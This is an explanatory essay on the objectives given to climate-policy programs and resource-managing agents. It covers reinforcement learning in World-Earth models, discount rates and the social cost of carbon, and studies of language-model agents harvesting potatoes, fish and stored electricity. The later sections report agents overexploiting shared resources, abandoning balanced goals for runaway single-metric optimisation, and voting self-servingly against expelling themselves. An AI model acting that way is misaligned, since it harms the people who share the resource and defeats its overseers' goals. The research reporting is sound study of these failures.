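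### A world described by three numbers

Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, trained a program to steer two simplified models of the world. The smaller model has three variables:

- $A$, the carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level, in billions of tonnes (GtC),
- $Y$, the world's yearly economic output in dollars,
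- $S$, the accumulated knowledge of how to produce renewable energy.

Output requires energy. The more people know about renewables, the cheaper these become and the larger their share of the supply. Fossil fuels provide the rest and add to $A$, which nature slowly draws down again. Knowledge grows as people use renewables and fades if they stop. Carbon in turn slows the economy:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = (\beta - \theta A)\,Y$$

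Here $\beta$ is a basic growth rate of 3% a year and $\theta = 0.0000857$ is the growth lost per GtC, so growth stops when $A$ reaches about 350.

The program must keep carbon below 345 GtC and output above $40 trillion a year. The carbon limit represents a planetary boundary, a limit on a natural process beyond which scientists see a growing risk of severe and possibly irreversible change. The output limit is a "social foundation" that represents a tolerable standard of living. Together they form a safe region like the one described at the start.

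At each step, the program can halve the basic growth rate, support renewables through a carbon tax or subsidies, do both, or do neither. Strnad and colleagues tried two rewards. The survival reward gives one point for each step inside the limits and none outside them. The distance reward grows with the distance from the limits, measured relative to where the world is now. A run ends when the world crosses a limit, so the program also loses any later reward.

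With both rewards, the program learned to stay inside the limits, along paths that an earlier algorithm had classified as impossible. It began by both slowing growth and supporting renewables, then dropped the growth measure. It had to drop this measure because, in the equation, growth stops at 175 GtC when $\beta$ is halved, and above that level the economy shrinks towards the $40 trillion floor.

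The outcome depends on how much people know about renewables when the program makes this switch. If they know enough, renewables take over, and the world reaches a state where any choice of measures will keep it safe. If they know too little, the economy keeps running on fossil fuels just above the floor. The program can hold it there forever by intervening repeatedly, but it can no longer reach the better state.

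With enough training, the distance reward always led to the renewable future. The survival reward led sometimes to that future and sometimes to the fossil-fuelled one, because both earn one point per step. An evaluator who checked only whether the world stayed within its limits would rate the two futures equally, although one is close to the permanent bare subsistence that Owe and Baum had in mind.

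The distance reward is biased towards economic growth, even though it looks like a safety rule. The state farthest from both limits has no excess carbon and infinite economic output. *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which reuses this reward, describes it as maximising output and renewable knowledge while staying away from the carbon boundary. The survival reward has the opposite bias, because the program loses no reward for halving the world's growth as long as output stays above the floor. *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023) tries a version that penalises the program for each measure it uses.

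### A harm after year 100

The second model has seven variables, including population, temperature and the carbon in plants and soils. Here the program can tax carbon, subsidise renewables and protect nature. The best rule it learned protected nature throughout and subsidised renewables most of the time. It delayed the carbon tax because an immediate tax would have pushed average consumption below the model's floor of $7,850 a year. The model's formula for well-being includes a term for what people gain from ecosystems, but its weight is set to zero, so nature counts only through its effects on carbon and the economy.

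Partway through training, the program often took no measures between years 20 and 60. This kept the world inside the limits for a while, but the world crossed the carbon boundary some time after year 100. The program needed many more runs to learn that it had to act early. With still more training its success rate fell again, possibly because its stored experience had come to hold too many examples from later years and too few from the decisive first decades. Random errors in the measurements it received could also greatly reduce its success rate.

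Discounting probably made the late crossing harder to unlearn. The program's discount factor was 0.96 per step. If a step is one year, a run that crosses a boundary in year 100 still earns 98% of the survival reward of a run that never crosses one. Under this objective, crossing a boundary only stops the program from collecting more points, and points that late add little to the total.

### Where the boundary lies and who pays for it

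345 GtC corresponds to about 440 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. A 2015 revision of the planetary boundaries put the climate boundary at 350 parts per million, with a zone of uncertainty up to 450. Scientists can defend either number, but the stricter one would leave the problem without a solution. The world passed 350 in the late 1980s, so every run that started from today's world would begin outside the safe region, and the program could never earn a survival point.

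Real damage also rises gradually, whereas under the survival reward, 344 GtC counts as perfectly safe and 346 GtC as a total failure. The distance reward avoids this sudden jump, but somebody then has to decide how a distance in carbon compares with a distance in dollars.

A boundary also doesn't determine who bears the cost of staying inside it. Spread over eight billion people, $40 trillion is $5,000 each, but billions of people could be living on far less than that average. When the program halves the world's growth, the model doesn't determine whose growth is cut. Chapman and colleagues use this study as an example of the power to define a problem, and add that private industry has clear incentives to influence which taxes and subsidies such a program may choose from.

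### Several governments, and costs in place of boundaries

A single decision-maker for the whole planet is the least realistic part of these models. RICE-N, a simulation presented by Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025) in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, instead has many regions that learn to negotiate and then set their own climate and economic policies, each with its own consumption as the reward. The paper compares bilateral deals and a "climate club", an idea related to carbon tariffs at the border, with no negotiation. It reports that both arrangements slowed warming significantly, reduced production only slightly and spread the burden more evenly.

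Training many programs together requires very many climate calculations. *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the climate model with a neural network that imitates it, which makes training over 100 times faster. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) adds negotiation to this set-up. Four identical countries propose and accept commitments to cut methane each year, then choose their actual policies. Each tries to minimise the sum of its own climate damage and policy costs.

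Each country has a small incentive to free-ride. If all four countries make the same effort, each scores −21.78. If one does less, it scores −21.69 and the other three fall to −21.87. The table shows the results when countries were penalized for breaking a commitment (the joint score excludes the penalties).

| Penalty | Joint score, range of three runs | Peak warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −89.5 to −88.2 | 1.54 to 1.56 |
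| Low | −85.9 to −85.1 | 1.47 to 1.48 |
| Medium | −85.6 to −85.3 | 1.47 |
| High | −88.5 to −85.7 | 1.47 to 1.48 |
| Equal effort, for comparison | −87.1 | 1.51 |

Commitments without a penalty achieved little. With a low penalty the countries broke 5 to 15 of 69 commitments, and with a medium one they broke none. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues conclude that a high penalty backfires because countries stop making ambitious commitments. The countries did stop making them, but peak warming was about the same as with a medium penalty. Only the joint score was worse, and with just three runs, a single bad run could explain the difference. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, since real countries differ in wealth, vulnerability and power.

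*GCAM-Gym* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one decision-maker and a much more detailed model, GCAM, which links energy, water, land, climate and the economy. A program sets a world carbon price every five years from 2025 to 2060. Its score is a weighted sum of penalties: 40% for warming above 1.5°C, 30% for cost, and 15% each for inequality and jumps in electricity prices. A separate test, which doesn't affect the score, checks whether warming stays below 2°C in 2060.

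One learning program, trained beforehand on a crude approximation of GCAM, never put a price on carbon. The recorded temperature reached 2.26°C, so the program missed the target every time. It still scored better (−0.85) than a standard search method (−0.90) that found a policy meeting the target in each of ten trials.

The weights show how this can happen. A policy that ends at 2.26°C loses 0.23 points in the last period. A policy whose carbon price raises revenue equal to 1% of world output in every period loses 0.21 points over the seven periods, although a government could return that money to its citizens. The inequality term compares emissions per person across five regions, so it also leaves out who pays.

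The scores are unreliable. Zhang, Tai and colleagues found faults in how their software ran the model and read its temperatures, and one policy's result for 2060 changed from −0.66°C to 1.96°C when they left out a faulty check. They won't consider the ranking of the methods valid until someone repeats the runs. The arithmetic of the weights doesn't depend on those temperature readings.

GCAM-Gym's score doesn't discount, but it excludes everything after 2060. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues stop at 2085 and add 15 years of expected damage. Most of the harm from today's emissions may come later than either date.

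### What a dollar of damage in a hundred years is worth

Economists who build climate models usually look centuries ahead and maximize discounted welfare, the sum of the well-being people get from consumption in every year, with a discount rate that gives later years less weight. This objective allows any amount of warming if the economic gains are large enough. Strnad and colleagues chose boundaries instead, partly because Barfuss and colleagues had found that the economic optimum can be neither sustainable nor safe.

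The usual formula for the discount rate goes back to the British mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published it in 1928:

$$\rho = \delta + \eta g$$

The pure rate of time preference $\delta$ is how much less people's well-being counts each year just because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is $g$. The number $\eta$ describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At $\eta = 1$, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and at $\eta = 2$ it is worth a quarter as much.

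The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government led by the economist Nicholas Stern, used $\delta = 0.1\%$ and $\eta = 1$. With growth of 1.3%, this gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Stern saw no ethical reason to value people less because they are born later, and kept 0.1% only to account for the chance that humanity dies out. The American economist William Nordhaus argued that the rate should match the returns people actually earn on investments. His reply to Stern used $\delta = 1.5\%$ and $\eta = 2$, which gives 5.5% with growth of 2%.

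| Yearly discount rate | Who used it | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | Stern | $249,000 |
| 2% | US guidance of 2023 | $138,000 |
| 3% | US guidance of 2003, lower rate | $52,000 |
| 5.5% | Nordhaus | $4,700 |
| 7% | US guidance of 2003, higher rate | $1,200 |

Stern would therefore pay up to 53 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same damage. Their difference in impatience ($\delta$) explains only a factor of about four, although people often describe the dispute in those terms. The rest comes from how rich they expect our descendants to be ($g$) and how much they think that should matter ($\eta$).

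These differences affect the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne. Dong, Tol and Wang (2024), in *Towards a representative social cost of carbon*, ran one climate-economy model with different values of $\delta$ and $\eta$. Stern's values give $48.80 per tonne of carbon, while those Nordhaus used in 2014 ($\delta = 1.5\%$, $\eta = 1.5$) give $15.80. These are about $13 and $4 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

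Strnad and colleagues point out that economists have no agreed theory for choosing a discount rate, and suggest that boundaries with a simple reward may be easier to justify. But their own discount factor of 0.96 is equivalent to a rate of 4.2% a year if a step is one year. This rate applies to survival points, not dollars, so it should be compared with $\delta$, and it is higher than even the 3% Nordhaus used for $\delta$ in 1992.

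### The case for discounting

One argument is opportunity cost. Suppose a government can spend $200,000 now to prevent $1 million of damage in a hundred years. At Stern's rate this is worthwhile. But if investments return 5.5%, the same $200,000 would grow to about $42 million, and our descendants could repair the damage and keep the rest. This is a strong argument against wasteful climate projects, but it holds only if somebody sets up a fund, every government for a century leaves it alone, and the money reaches the people who suffer the damage. Money must also be able to replace what they lost, which is doubtful for an extinct species.

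Another reason to give future losses less weight is that our descendants will probably be richer. At 1.3% growth, the average person in a hundred years will have 3.6 times today's income, and at 2% about seven times. Asking poor people today to make sacrifices for rich people in the future seems unfair. But even if the average person is richer, a farmer in a flooded delta may still be poor. The argument also depends on growth, which climate change may reduce. In Strnad's smaller model, the economy shrinks once carbon passes 350 GtC. The growth rate $g$ is then negative, and the same formula gives future losses more weight.

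The economist Partha Dasgupta objected that Stern's values would demand extreme saving. In a very simple economy where all income comes from investments that return 4%, the ideal plan saves until the discount rate equals the return:

$$4\% = 0.1\% + 1 \times g$$

Consumption should therefore grow by 3.9% a year, which requires people to reinvest 3.9/4 = 97.5% of their income. Hardly anyone believes we owe our descendants that much. But the result depends on $\eta$ as well as $\delta$. With $\eta = 2$ and the same near-zero time preference, the saving rate drops to 49%, and technical progress lowers it further. So the objection is stronger against Stern's combination of values than against the principle that birth dates shouldn't matter.

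There is also a democratic argument for higher discount rates. Dong and colleagues combined surveys of attitudes to time and risk in 76 countries with a survey of 181 economists. The median economist's values imply a social cost of $24 per tonne of carbon, the median country's about $10, and the median person's $4. Dong and colleagues conclude that published estimates are unrepresentative and too high. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, similarly worries that the welfare functions economists study are often far from what people prefer. But the 76-country survey measured how patient people are in general, and Dong and colleagues had to assume that the same patience should guide a society's choices. The survey also could not include future generations.

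### When the rate is inside the software

*Sustainable AI and Intergenerational Justice* (Halsband, 2022) starts from an imbalance of power, in which people alive now can harm future people but not the other way round. People alive now also bear most of the costs of climate policy, while future people get most of the benefits, so those who choose the discount rate gain from setting it high. As AI takes over parts of the models that advise governments, the discount rate may end up inside a system whose users never see it. They would then get what looks like a technical result but depends on a judgement about how much future people count.

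Forecasts of energy demand decades ahead also depend on assumptions about what people will want, and software that learns from past data will tend to project today's preferences onto them. Halsband calls this "intergenerational transfer bias". People now emit carbon dioxide in order to travel and heat their homes, but their descendants may do both by quite different means. The usual remedy for unfair software is to consult the people affected, which is impossible when they haven't been born. Halsband therefore asks developers to make the discount rate, the time frame, the cost calculations and the assumed preferences visible and open to revision.

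Halsband concedes that discounting is much older than AI, and that current policy often fails the same standard. In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against parts of the country's climate law because they shifted too much of the burden onto the future. The court could read the law and see what it did. Software would need to be just as legible to be corrected in this way, and publication alone may not achieve that. Strnad and colleagues published their discount factor in an appendix, among technical settings such as the learning rate, where a reader who wasn't looking for an ethical assumption would probably miss it.

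Disclosing the discount rate also doesn't settle which rate is right, and in the United States the rate has changed with the government. Under federal guidance issued in 2003, agencies were to use 3% and 7%. Under President Obama, officials mainly used 3% for the social cost of carbon and counted damage worldwide. The first Trump administration used 3% and 7% and counted only damage within the United States, which lowered the estimate to between $1 and $7 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The Biden administration returned to $51 in 2021. In 2023 it lowered the general rate to 2%, and the Environmental Protection Agency adopted a central estimate of $190.

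In January 2025, President Trump withdrew the official estimates and ordered a return to the 2003 guidance. That May, the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a price on greenhouse gas damage unless a law plainly requires it.

The discount rate is only one of the settings behind such figures. Dong and colleagues' model gives about $8 per tonne of carbon dioxide at a 2% rate, less than a twentieth of the agency's figure, partly because it assumes societies become less vulnerable as they get richer. But the rate is the easiest setting to change. In 2024, software following the federal guidance would have valued $1 million of damage a century away at $138,000. A year later, it would have valued that damage at either $52,000 or $1,200, without any new finding about the climate.

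## Language-model agents that manage a renewable resource

The programs in the fishing and climate studies learned from a reward formula and a discount factor that people had specified. A language-model agent, a large language model that repeatedly chooses actions and sees some of their results, usually gets neither, and nobody trains it for the particular lake or power supply it will manage. Its objective is an instruction in ordinary words, such as to keep its own electricity supply going, which rarely specifies how much next year matters compared with today. The only way to find out how the agent weighs the two is to let it make many decisions in a row and measure how much of the resource is left.

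*Beyond the greenwash* (2026) describes both the hope that language models could make up for people's selfish, short-term reasoning and the worry that they could amplify it. Researchers have started to test this by putting agents in charge of simulated potatoes, fish and stored electricity.

### One agent and a field of potatoes

The simplest test has one agent and one resource. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, told a language model how many potatoes were growing in a field and asked it how many to harvest. The prompt explained that potatoes left in the ground lead to more regrowth, that the field has a maximum, and that the harvest should not vary much. Each run lasted 100 steps, and the model could always see the full record of its earlier choices and rewards. If $P$ potatoes are available and the model harvests $h$, the next step begins with

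$$\min\left(20,\ (P - h + 1)^{1.1}\right)$$

potatoes. A good rule is easy to find. When the field is full, a harvest of five leaves 15 potatoes, and these grow back to 20 by the next step. The model can therefore take five every time, for ever. If it strips the field, it gets one potato per step from then on.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested two small models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, running each ten times. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much, which held back regrowth, though it never emptied the field for good. But GPT-4o mini let the field fill up and then harvested too little. One of its runs ended with harvests of 2, 3, 4, 2, 3 and 4 from a full field, an average of three when five were available. An evaluator who checked only the stock would have rated this run highly, although it wasted two fifths of the food.

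In other *BioBlue* tests, the model must keep a quantity close to a target, as a body does with its temperature. Random changes push the quantity up and down. The model can add to it but not subtract, so after an overshoot it has to wait for random changes to bring the quantity back down. The model earns one point for each unit it adds. When the quantity is more than ten units from the target, the model loses ten points per step for each unit of the difference.

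With one such quantity, both models mostly succeeded. With two independent quantities, they often managed both for dozens of steps and then started to drive one far above its target. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini raised the amount it added by five units at a time until it was adding 325 in a single step. By then the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target of 100. Under the paper's formula, that step gained 325 points and lost about 110,000.

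The last task resembles the district with its fields and wetland, because there are two stores and each further unit in a store is worth less than the one before. The model can add ten units per step across both stores, and it loses points if they become unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku had them almost level after seven steps, at 149 and 151. It then began adding everything to the first store and finished with 1,076 and 154. Splitting the same units evenly would have scored about a third more, even without the penalty. In the last step, the penalty was 460 points and the gain was less than one. Adding a sentence to the prompt about the benefits of balance helped, but some runs still failed.

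These failures differ from most of the earlier ones because the objective was complete. The model received a separate score for every goal, and the behaviour that people wanted also scored best. Including the long-term goal in the objective is therefore not enough if the agent stops acting on it halfway through.

How often this happens is unclear, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish their logs but no failure rates. Some runs went well to the end. In a post about the project, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averaging over runs would hide the problem. If one run overfills the first store and another overfills the second, the average looks balanced. This is a good reason not to report averages, but they could still have counted the failed runs.

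They offer four possible explanations:

- The model continues the pattern of its own recent answers and pays less and less attention to the instructions.
- It falls back on maximising one number, which is the usual aim in reinforcement learning.
- Its training added several goals together in a simple weighted sum, which often makes it best to pursue one goal and drop the rest.
- A long, repetitive task gradually shifts the model's internal state.

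They haven't tested any of these explanations. The first would be easy to check, because the tasks can be solved without the record of past steps, so researchers could hide it. The 2, 3, 4 pattern in the potato field does look like a model copying its own past steps.

### Five agents and a lake

An agent that manages a field alone bears all of the later loss from overusing it. When several agents share a resource such as a fishery, each keeps all of the extra fish it catches but bears only part of the later loss. GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests groups of language-model agents in this situation. Most groups failed to preserve the resource, according to the summary in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026).

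Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, built a newer version of the fishing game. Five agents share a lake that can hold 100 units of fish. After each round, the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity, so the agents can take 50 units a round, or ten each, indefinitely. If each agent takes 12, only two more than the sustainable amount, the lake holds 80 units at the start of the second round and 40 at the start of the third, and is empty by the end of that round.

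Each agent needs seven units per round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and when these run out it leaves the game permanently. Five agents need only 35 units, which the full lake can easily supply. They can also talk to each other.

Rehm ran this game five times with each of eight models from four providers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. The group got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in only 21 of the 40 runs (52.5%). So models released well after GovSim still often fail to share a lake that has more than enough fish, and being able to talk doesn't reliably prevent this.

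In a harder version, the lake's capacity falls over time to 65. The total supply over the 12 rounds is just enough for five agents, but only if they save fish in the early rounds for the later ones. Only 2 of 40 groups did this successfully.

### Four electricity users and a shared reserve

The GovSim results leave open whether the agents could have done better by looking after their own interests more carefully. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed their experiment to find out. Four agents each play an electricity user who also produces some power. Each has 7.25 kWh to spare during the day and needs 10 kWh at night. Even if each agent stores all its spare power in its own battery, it falls 2.75 kWh short, for a total shortfall of 11 kWh across the group.

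A shared reserve can cover the difference. In each round, an agent decides how much spare power to store, how much to put into the reserve, how much flexible demand to switch off, and how much power to request from the reserve at night. If the requests exceed what the reserve holds, each agent gets the same fraction of its request, and the electricity grid supplies the rest at a cost. The researchers call this grid power "fallback energy".

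The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts with 30. It refills according to the logistic equation from the fisheries models, so it refills fastest when it is half full, the level that corresponds to maximum sustainable yield. An empty reserve doesn't refill unless the agents add energy. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that no real battery refills this way. Heavy use also slowly reduces the reserve's capacity.

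The main series of tests varies only how fast the reserve refills. The group's shortfall is always 11 kWh per round, while the maximum refill is 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh. The ratio of demand to renewal is therefore 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. When it is above 1, the group can't cover its full shortfall from the reserve for long.

Each agent is prompted to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasts. It is told that the reserve is finite and that heavy use can reduce future capacity for the whole group, but it is not asked to preserve the reserve or cooperate. The agents can't communicate. They are given the current state of the reserve but no record of who took what, and they aren't told that the run ends after 24 rounds.

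Each run used four copies of one model, either OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or xAI's Grok-4.3. There were ten runs for each model and condition, and 180 in total. The main measure is the reserve gap,

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\max(0,\ S^*_t - S_t)}{S^*_t},$$

where $S_t$ is the energy left at the end of round $t$ and $S^*_t$ is half the reserve's current capacity. A gap of 0 means that the reserve never closed a round below half full, and a gap of 1 would mean that it was empty throughout. The last two rows of the table are calculations that the researchers made for comparison.

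| | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Self-interested users, discount factor 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| Self-interested users, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models left the reserve in good condition when demand did not exceed renewal, but ran it down when demand was higher than renewal. When demand was 1.2 times renewal, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs. The agents saw no record of their earlier choices, so they can't have been copying their own past answers, which was the first explanation for the *BioBlue* failures.

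At a ratio of 1.2, demand exceeds the fastest refill by 1.83 kWh per round. If each agent had cut its use by a little under half a kilowatt-hour every night, less than 5% of its demand, the reserve would have stayed about half full.

The agents did hold back somewhat. By the paper's refill equation, ignoring wear, a group that requested its full shortfall every night would empty the reserve in the tenth round. In the runs that emptied it, the models took between 14 and 20 rounds on average. The zeros in the first two columns don't show that the models conserve anything, because demand in those conditions is no higher than renewal, and by the same equation agents can ask for everything they need without doing damage. The zeros do show that the prompt doesn't cause overuse on its own, which is why the researchers included those conditions.

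### How patient the agents would have had to be

The researchers calculated what ideal decision-makers would do with the same reserve. They gave each kilowatt-hour of fallback energy a cost of 1 and each kilowatt-hour of switched-off demand a cost of 0.5, and discounted costs in later rounds. They did the calculation for a planner who minimises the total cost for all four users, and for four users who each minimise only their own cost.

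With a discount factor of 0.95, the reserve survives under both calculations at every ratio. Self-interest would have been enough to save it, provided that each user cared enough about its own future supply. This is the study's most surprising result, because self-interest is usually expected to ruin shared resources.

The trade-off for a single user explains why. At a ratio of 1.2, each user loses about 0.23 per round in switched-off demand by keeping the reserve half full. Once the reserve is empty, each user loses up to 2.75 per round by relying on fallback energy. A shortage 14 rounds away keeps 49% of its weight at a discount factor of 0.95, but only 23% at 0.90. A self-interested user also ignores how its saving helps the other three users. Self-interested users drain the reserve at 0.90 but preserve it at 0.94. The planner preserves it even at 0.90, so collapse in this model requires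 both impatience and divided responsibility.

The three models' results match those of self-interested users with discount factors between 0.90 and 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore say that the groups behave like impatient optimisers, but do not claim that the models contain a discount factor. Poor planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could produce the same results.

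The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the ideal users' behaviour is calculated from the exact equations, while an agent sees only the reserve's present level, condition, capacity and expected inflow. The calculation covers only users who always take the same fractions, and its solution is approximate, so it might miss a solution in which even patient users drain the reserve. It still shows that well-informed users could have kept the reserve, and that they could have had selfish reasons to do so.

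Higher reasoning effort did not reliably reduce the gap. When the researchers repeated the test at a ratio of 1.2 with higher reasoning effort, Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's stayed at about 0.58, but neither change was statistically significant. Faster renewal did not help either when demand rose enough to keep the ratio at 1.2, and the gaps were between 0.63 and 0.72.

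### Why a check of single answers would miss this

Suppose a reviewer reads an answer in which one of these agents needs 2.75 kWh and requests that amount. The request follows the agent's instructions and harms nobody that night. The same request is sustainable at a ratio of 0.8 but ruinous at 1.2, and the answer doesn't show which ratio applies. The harm comes from four such requests every night for weeks, so a reviewer has to run the whole group and track the reserve to find it.

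A short test of the group would not be enough. At a ratio of 1.2, 93% to 99% of the fallback energy came in the second half of the run, so an evaluator checking the users' electricity supply after 12 rounds would have seen almost no problem.

Even 24 rounds are too few to judge the models by supply alone. If the reserve delivered no more than it could replace, users would go short by 1.83 kWh per round, or 44 kWh over the run. The models used only 17 to 40 kWh of fallback energy, partly because they also consumed the 30 kWh in the reserve at the start. Draining the reserve therefore looks better over 24 rounds, but about three more rounds with an empty reserve would reverse the result. The decline was visible much earlier in the reserve's level, which on average dropped below half of capacity between rounds 5 and 7.

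### Rules that the agents write themselves

The belief that shared resources end in ruin owes much to *The Tragedy of the Commons*, a 1968 article by the American ecologist Garrett Hardin. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that they often don't. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined communities that had looked after pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations to find what they had in common. They had clear limits on who could use the resource and how much each user could take. The users had a say in the rules, monitored each other, and punished violations mildly at first and more severely if they continued. They had cheap ways to settle disputes, outside authorities respected their right to organise, and they ran large systems at several levels.

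The energy experiment deliberately leaves out nearly all of this. Its agents can't see who takes what, punish anyone or agree on a limit. It shows what happens without institutions, and Ostrom's work gives little reason to expect people to do much better in the same position.

Rehm let the agents create institutions. After each round of fishing, they discuss the situation and may propose laws, written as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, impose fines, move fish between accounts or a common treasury, or remove an agent from the group. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the game and shows the voters a summary of its effects. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and stays in force.

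Rehm compared groups with and without this power in the full lake and in the two shrinking ones. The second shrinking lake falls to a capacity of 56, which yields 28 units per round. This is enough to feed exactly four agents, so the group needs savings to feed all five. Rehm also tested three variants of the game with this second shrinking lake, each with one change.

| Lake | Runs without starvation, no laws | Runs without starvation, with laws |
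|---|---|---|
| Capacity stays at 100 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Capacity falls to 65 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Capacity falls to 56 | 0% | 2.5% |
| Falls to 56, models reason at length | not tested | 27.5% |
| Falls to 56, one agent can pass laws alone | not tested | 15.0% |
| Falls to 56, treasury starts with 100 units | not tested | 27.5% |

Self-government seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the difference is no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for making six such comparisons (p = 0.21). When fish were scarce, the power to make laws had almost no effect.

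In the table, a run is a success if the game lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves. Expelled agents do not count as starved, so a group can succeed even if it expels members. All 11 successful groups that reasoned at length had expelled at least one member, while 10 of the 11 successful groups with a full treasury kept all five. The two versions have the same score, but most people would consider the second outcome far better.

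The treasury result is also less impressive than it seems. At the lake's lowest yield, five agents are seven units short per round, or 84 units over the game. A treasury of 100 units could therefore have fed everyone to the end if the agents fished sustainably, but three quarters of the groups still didn't manage it.

Rehm traces much of the failure to the vote. Agents proposed expelling a member named in the summary in 17% of their laws, but only 1.6% of these proposals passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits. The agents could evidently work out that the lake could no longer feed five, but they didn't act on it together. They also voted in their own interest. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B approved its own proposals 85% of the time when the summary named another agent for expulsion, and 3% of the time when it named Qwen's own agent.

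Rehm tested how the timing of harm affects these votes by changing only when a law would expel someone. If the expulsion happened at once, the summary named the victim, and 8% of the votes were in favour. If it would happen in a later crisis, the summary showed no effects yet, and 55% were in favour. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap, although most of them described the expulsion correctly in their own words. People who use such agents to review plans should be wary of this, because environmental harm also typically comes later and falls on nobody in particular.

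### How far these results carry

The simulated worlds are much simpler than real ones, so a realistic version might turn out better or worse. Real electricity users have contracts and bills, a network operator watches the reserve, and somebody would probably intervene before it was empty. But the simplicity also makes the task easier, because every user in the energy experiment has the same needs and nothing happens by chance. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that in laboratory studies with people, uncertainty about the resource and differences between users increase overuse.

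Neither *BioBlue* nor the energy study tested people on the same tasks, so they can't show that language models are worse stewards than we are. The history of fishing suggests that people are not very good at managing renewable resources.

The choice of models is a more serious limitation. *BioBlue* used two small models from 2024, and the later studies relied mostly on small or mid-sized ones from 2025 and 2026. None of the three studies tested the strongest models available in October 2026, so their findings may not hold for those models. Still, across different simulations and models from several companies and years, groups repeatedly overused a resource when it became scarce. Longer reasoning improved survival in Rehm's game and helped Gemini with the reserve, which suggests that stronger models could do better. But it didn't help GPT or Grok, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite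 other experiments in which better reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation.

The results also depend on wording. In one of Rehm's tests, agents vote on a law that would remove them from the group, and approval ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on a single added sentence. The energy study used only one prompt, and adding a sentence that asked the agents to preserve the reserve might have changed its results greatly.

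Even if one sentence can fix the problem, somebody has to foresee the shortage to write that sentence, and has to test it when resources are scarce. In Rehm's test, the sentences that made the largest difference under severe scarcity changed approval by less than ten percentage points when fish were abundant. Training a model to favor environmental protection may not be a lasting solution either. *Beyond the greenwash* cites safety research that found the effects of such training are often "only a few tokens deep", meaning that they mainly shape the first few words of an answer. The research also found that later training for another purpose can remove these effects almost by accident.

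### A target and a limit

Agents at work will often have a performance target, such as a level of output or sales, along with laws and safety rules they are supposed to obey. In the energy experiment, each agent's target was its own supply, and the prompt presented the danger to the group as a fact, not a rule. No agent in the three studies was told to respect a legal or safety limit that conflicted with its target, so the studies provide little evidence on how often agents would break one.

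*BioBlue* offers weak evidence on the difference between a hard constraint and a weighted goal. In the task with two stores, the software rejected any addition above ten units per step. The models rarely if ever tried to exceed this limit, even in runs where they ignored a penalty of hundreds of points for letting the stores become unequal. The evidence is weak because trying to exceed the limit would have gained them nothing. Still, the software enforced the limit whatever the model did, while keeping the stores balanced depended on the model continuing to pursue that goal for 100 steps.

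The same approach would work for the electricity reserve. Its software could refuse to deliver more each night than the reserve had gained during the day. Apart from the slow loss of capacity through wear, the reserve would then stay at its starting level regardless of the agents' requests or the wording of their prompts. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not test this or any other remedy. The limit would also leave users short of electricity from the first night, and the operator would have to defend that shortage to them while the reserve still looked half full.

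## Data centres that shift work to hours of cleaner electricity

Software already decides when some real data centres draw electricity. The emissions from a kilowatt-hour depend on which power plants are running, so a company can try to reduce them through carbon-aware scheduling, which delays work until more of the supply comes from wind or sun. Unlike the users who drained the shared reserve, the software has an environmental goal in its objective from the start. But it needs a measure of how clean the electricity is each hour, and the most widely available measure can lead it to choose the wrong hours.

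### How Google delays its computing

Radovanović, Koningstein and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters*, describe a system that Google runs across its data centres worldwide. It plans one day ahead:

1. A data company, Tomorrow (now Electricity Maps), forecasts the average carbon intensity of each local grid for every hour of the next day. This is the emissions per unit of all electricity on the grid.
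2. Google forecasts how much computing each cluster of machines will have to do and how much of it can wait. Video processing, simulations and machine learning can wait if they finish within 24 hours. Search, Maps and the work of cloud customers can't.
3. Statistical models convert the computing into electricity use.
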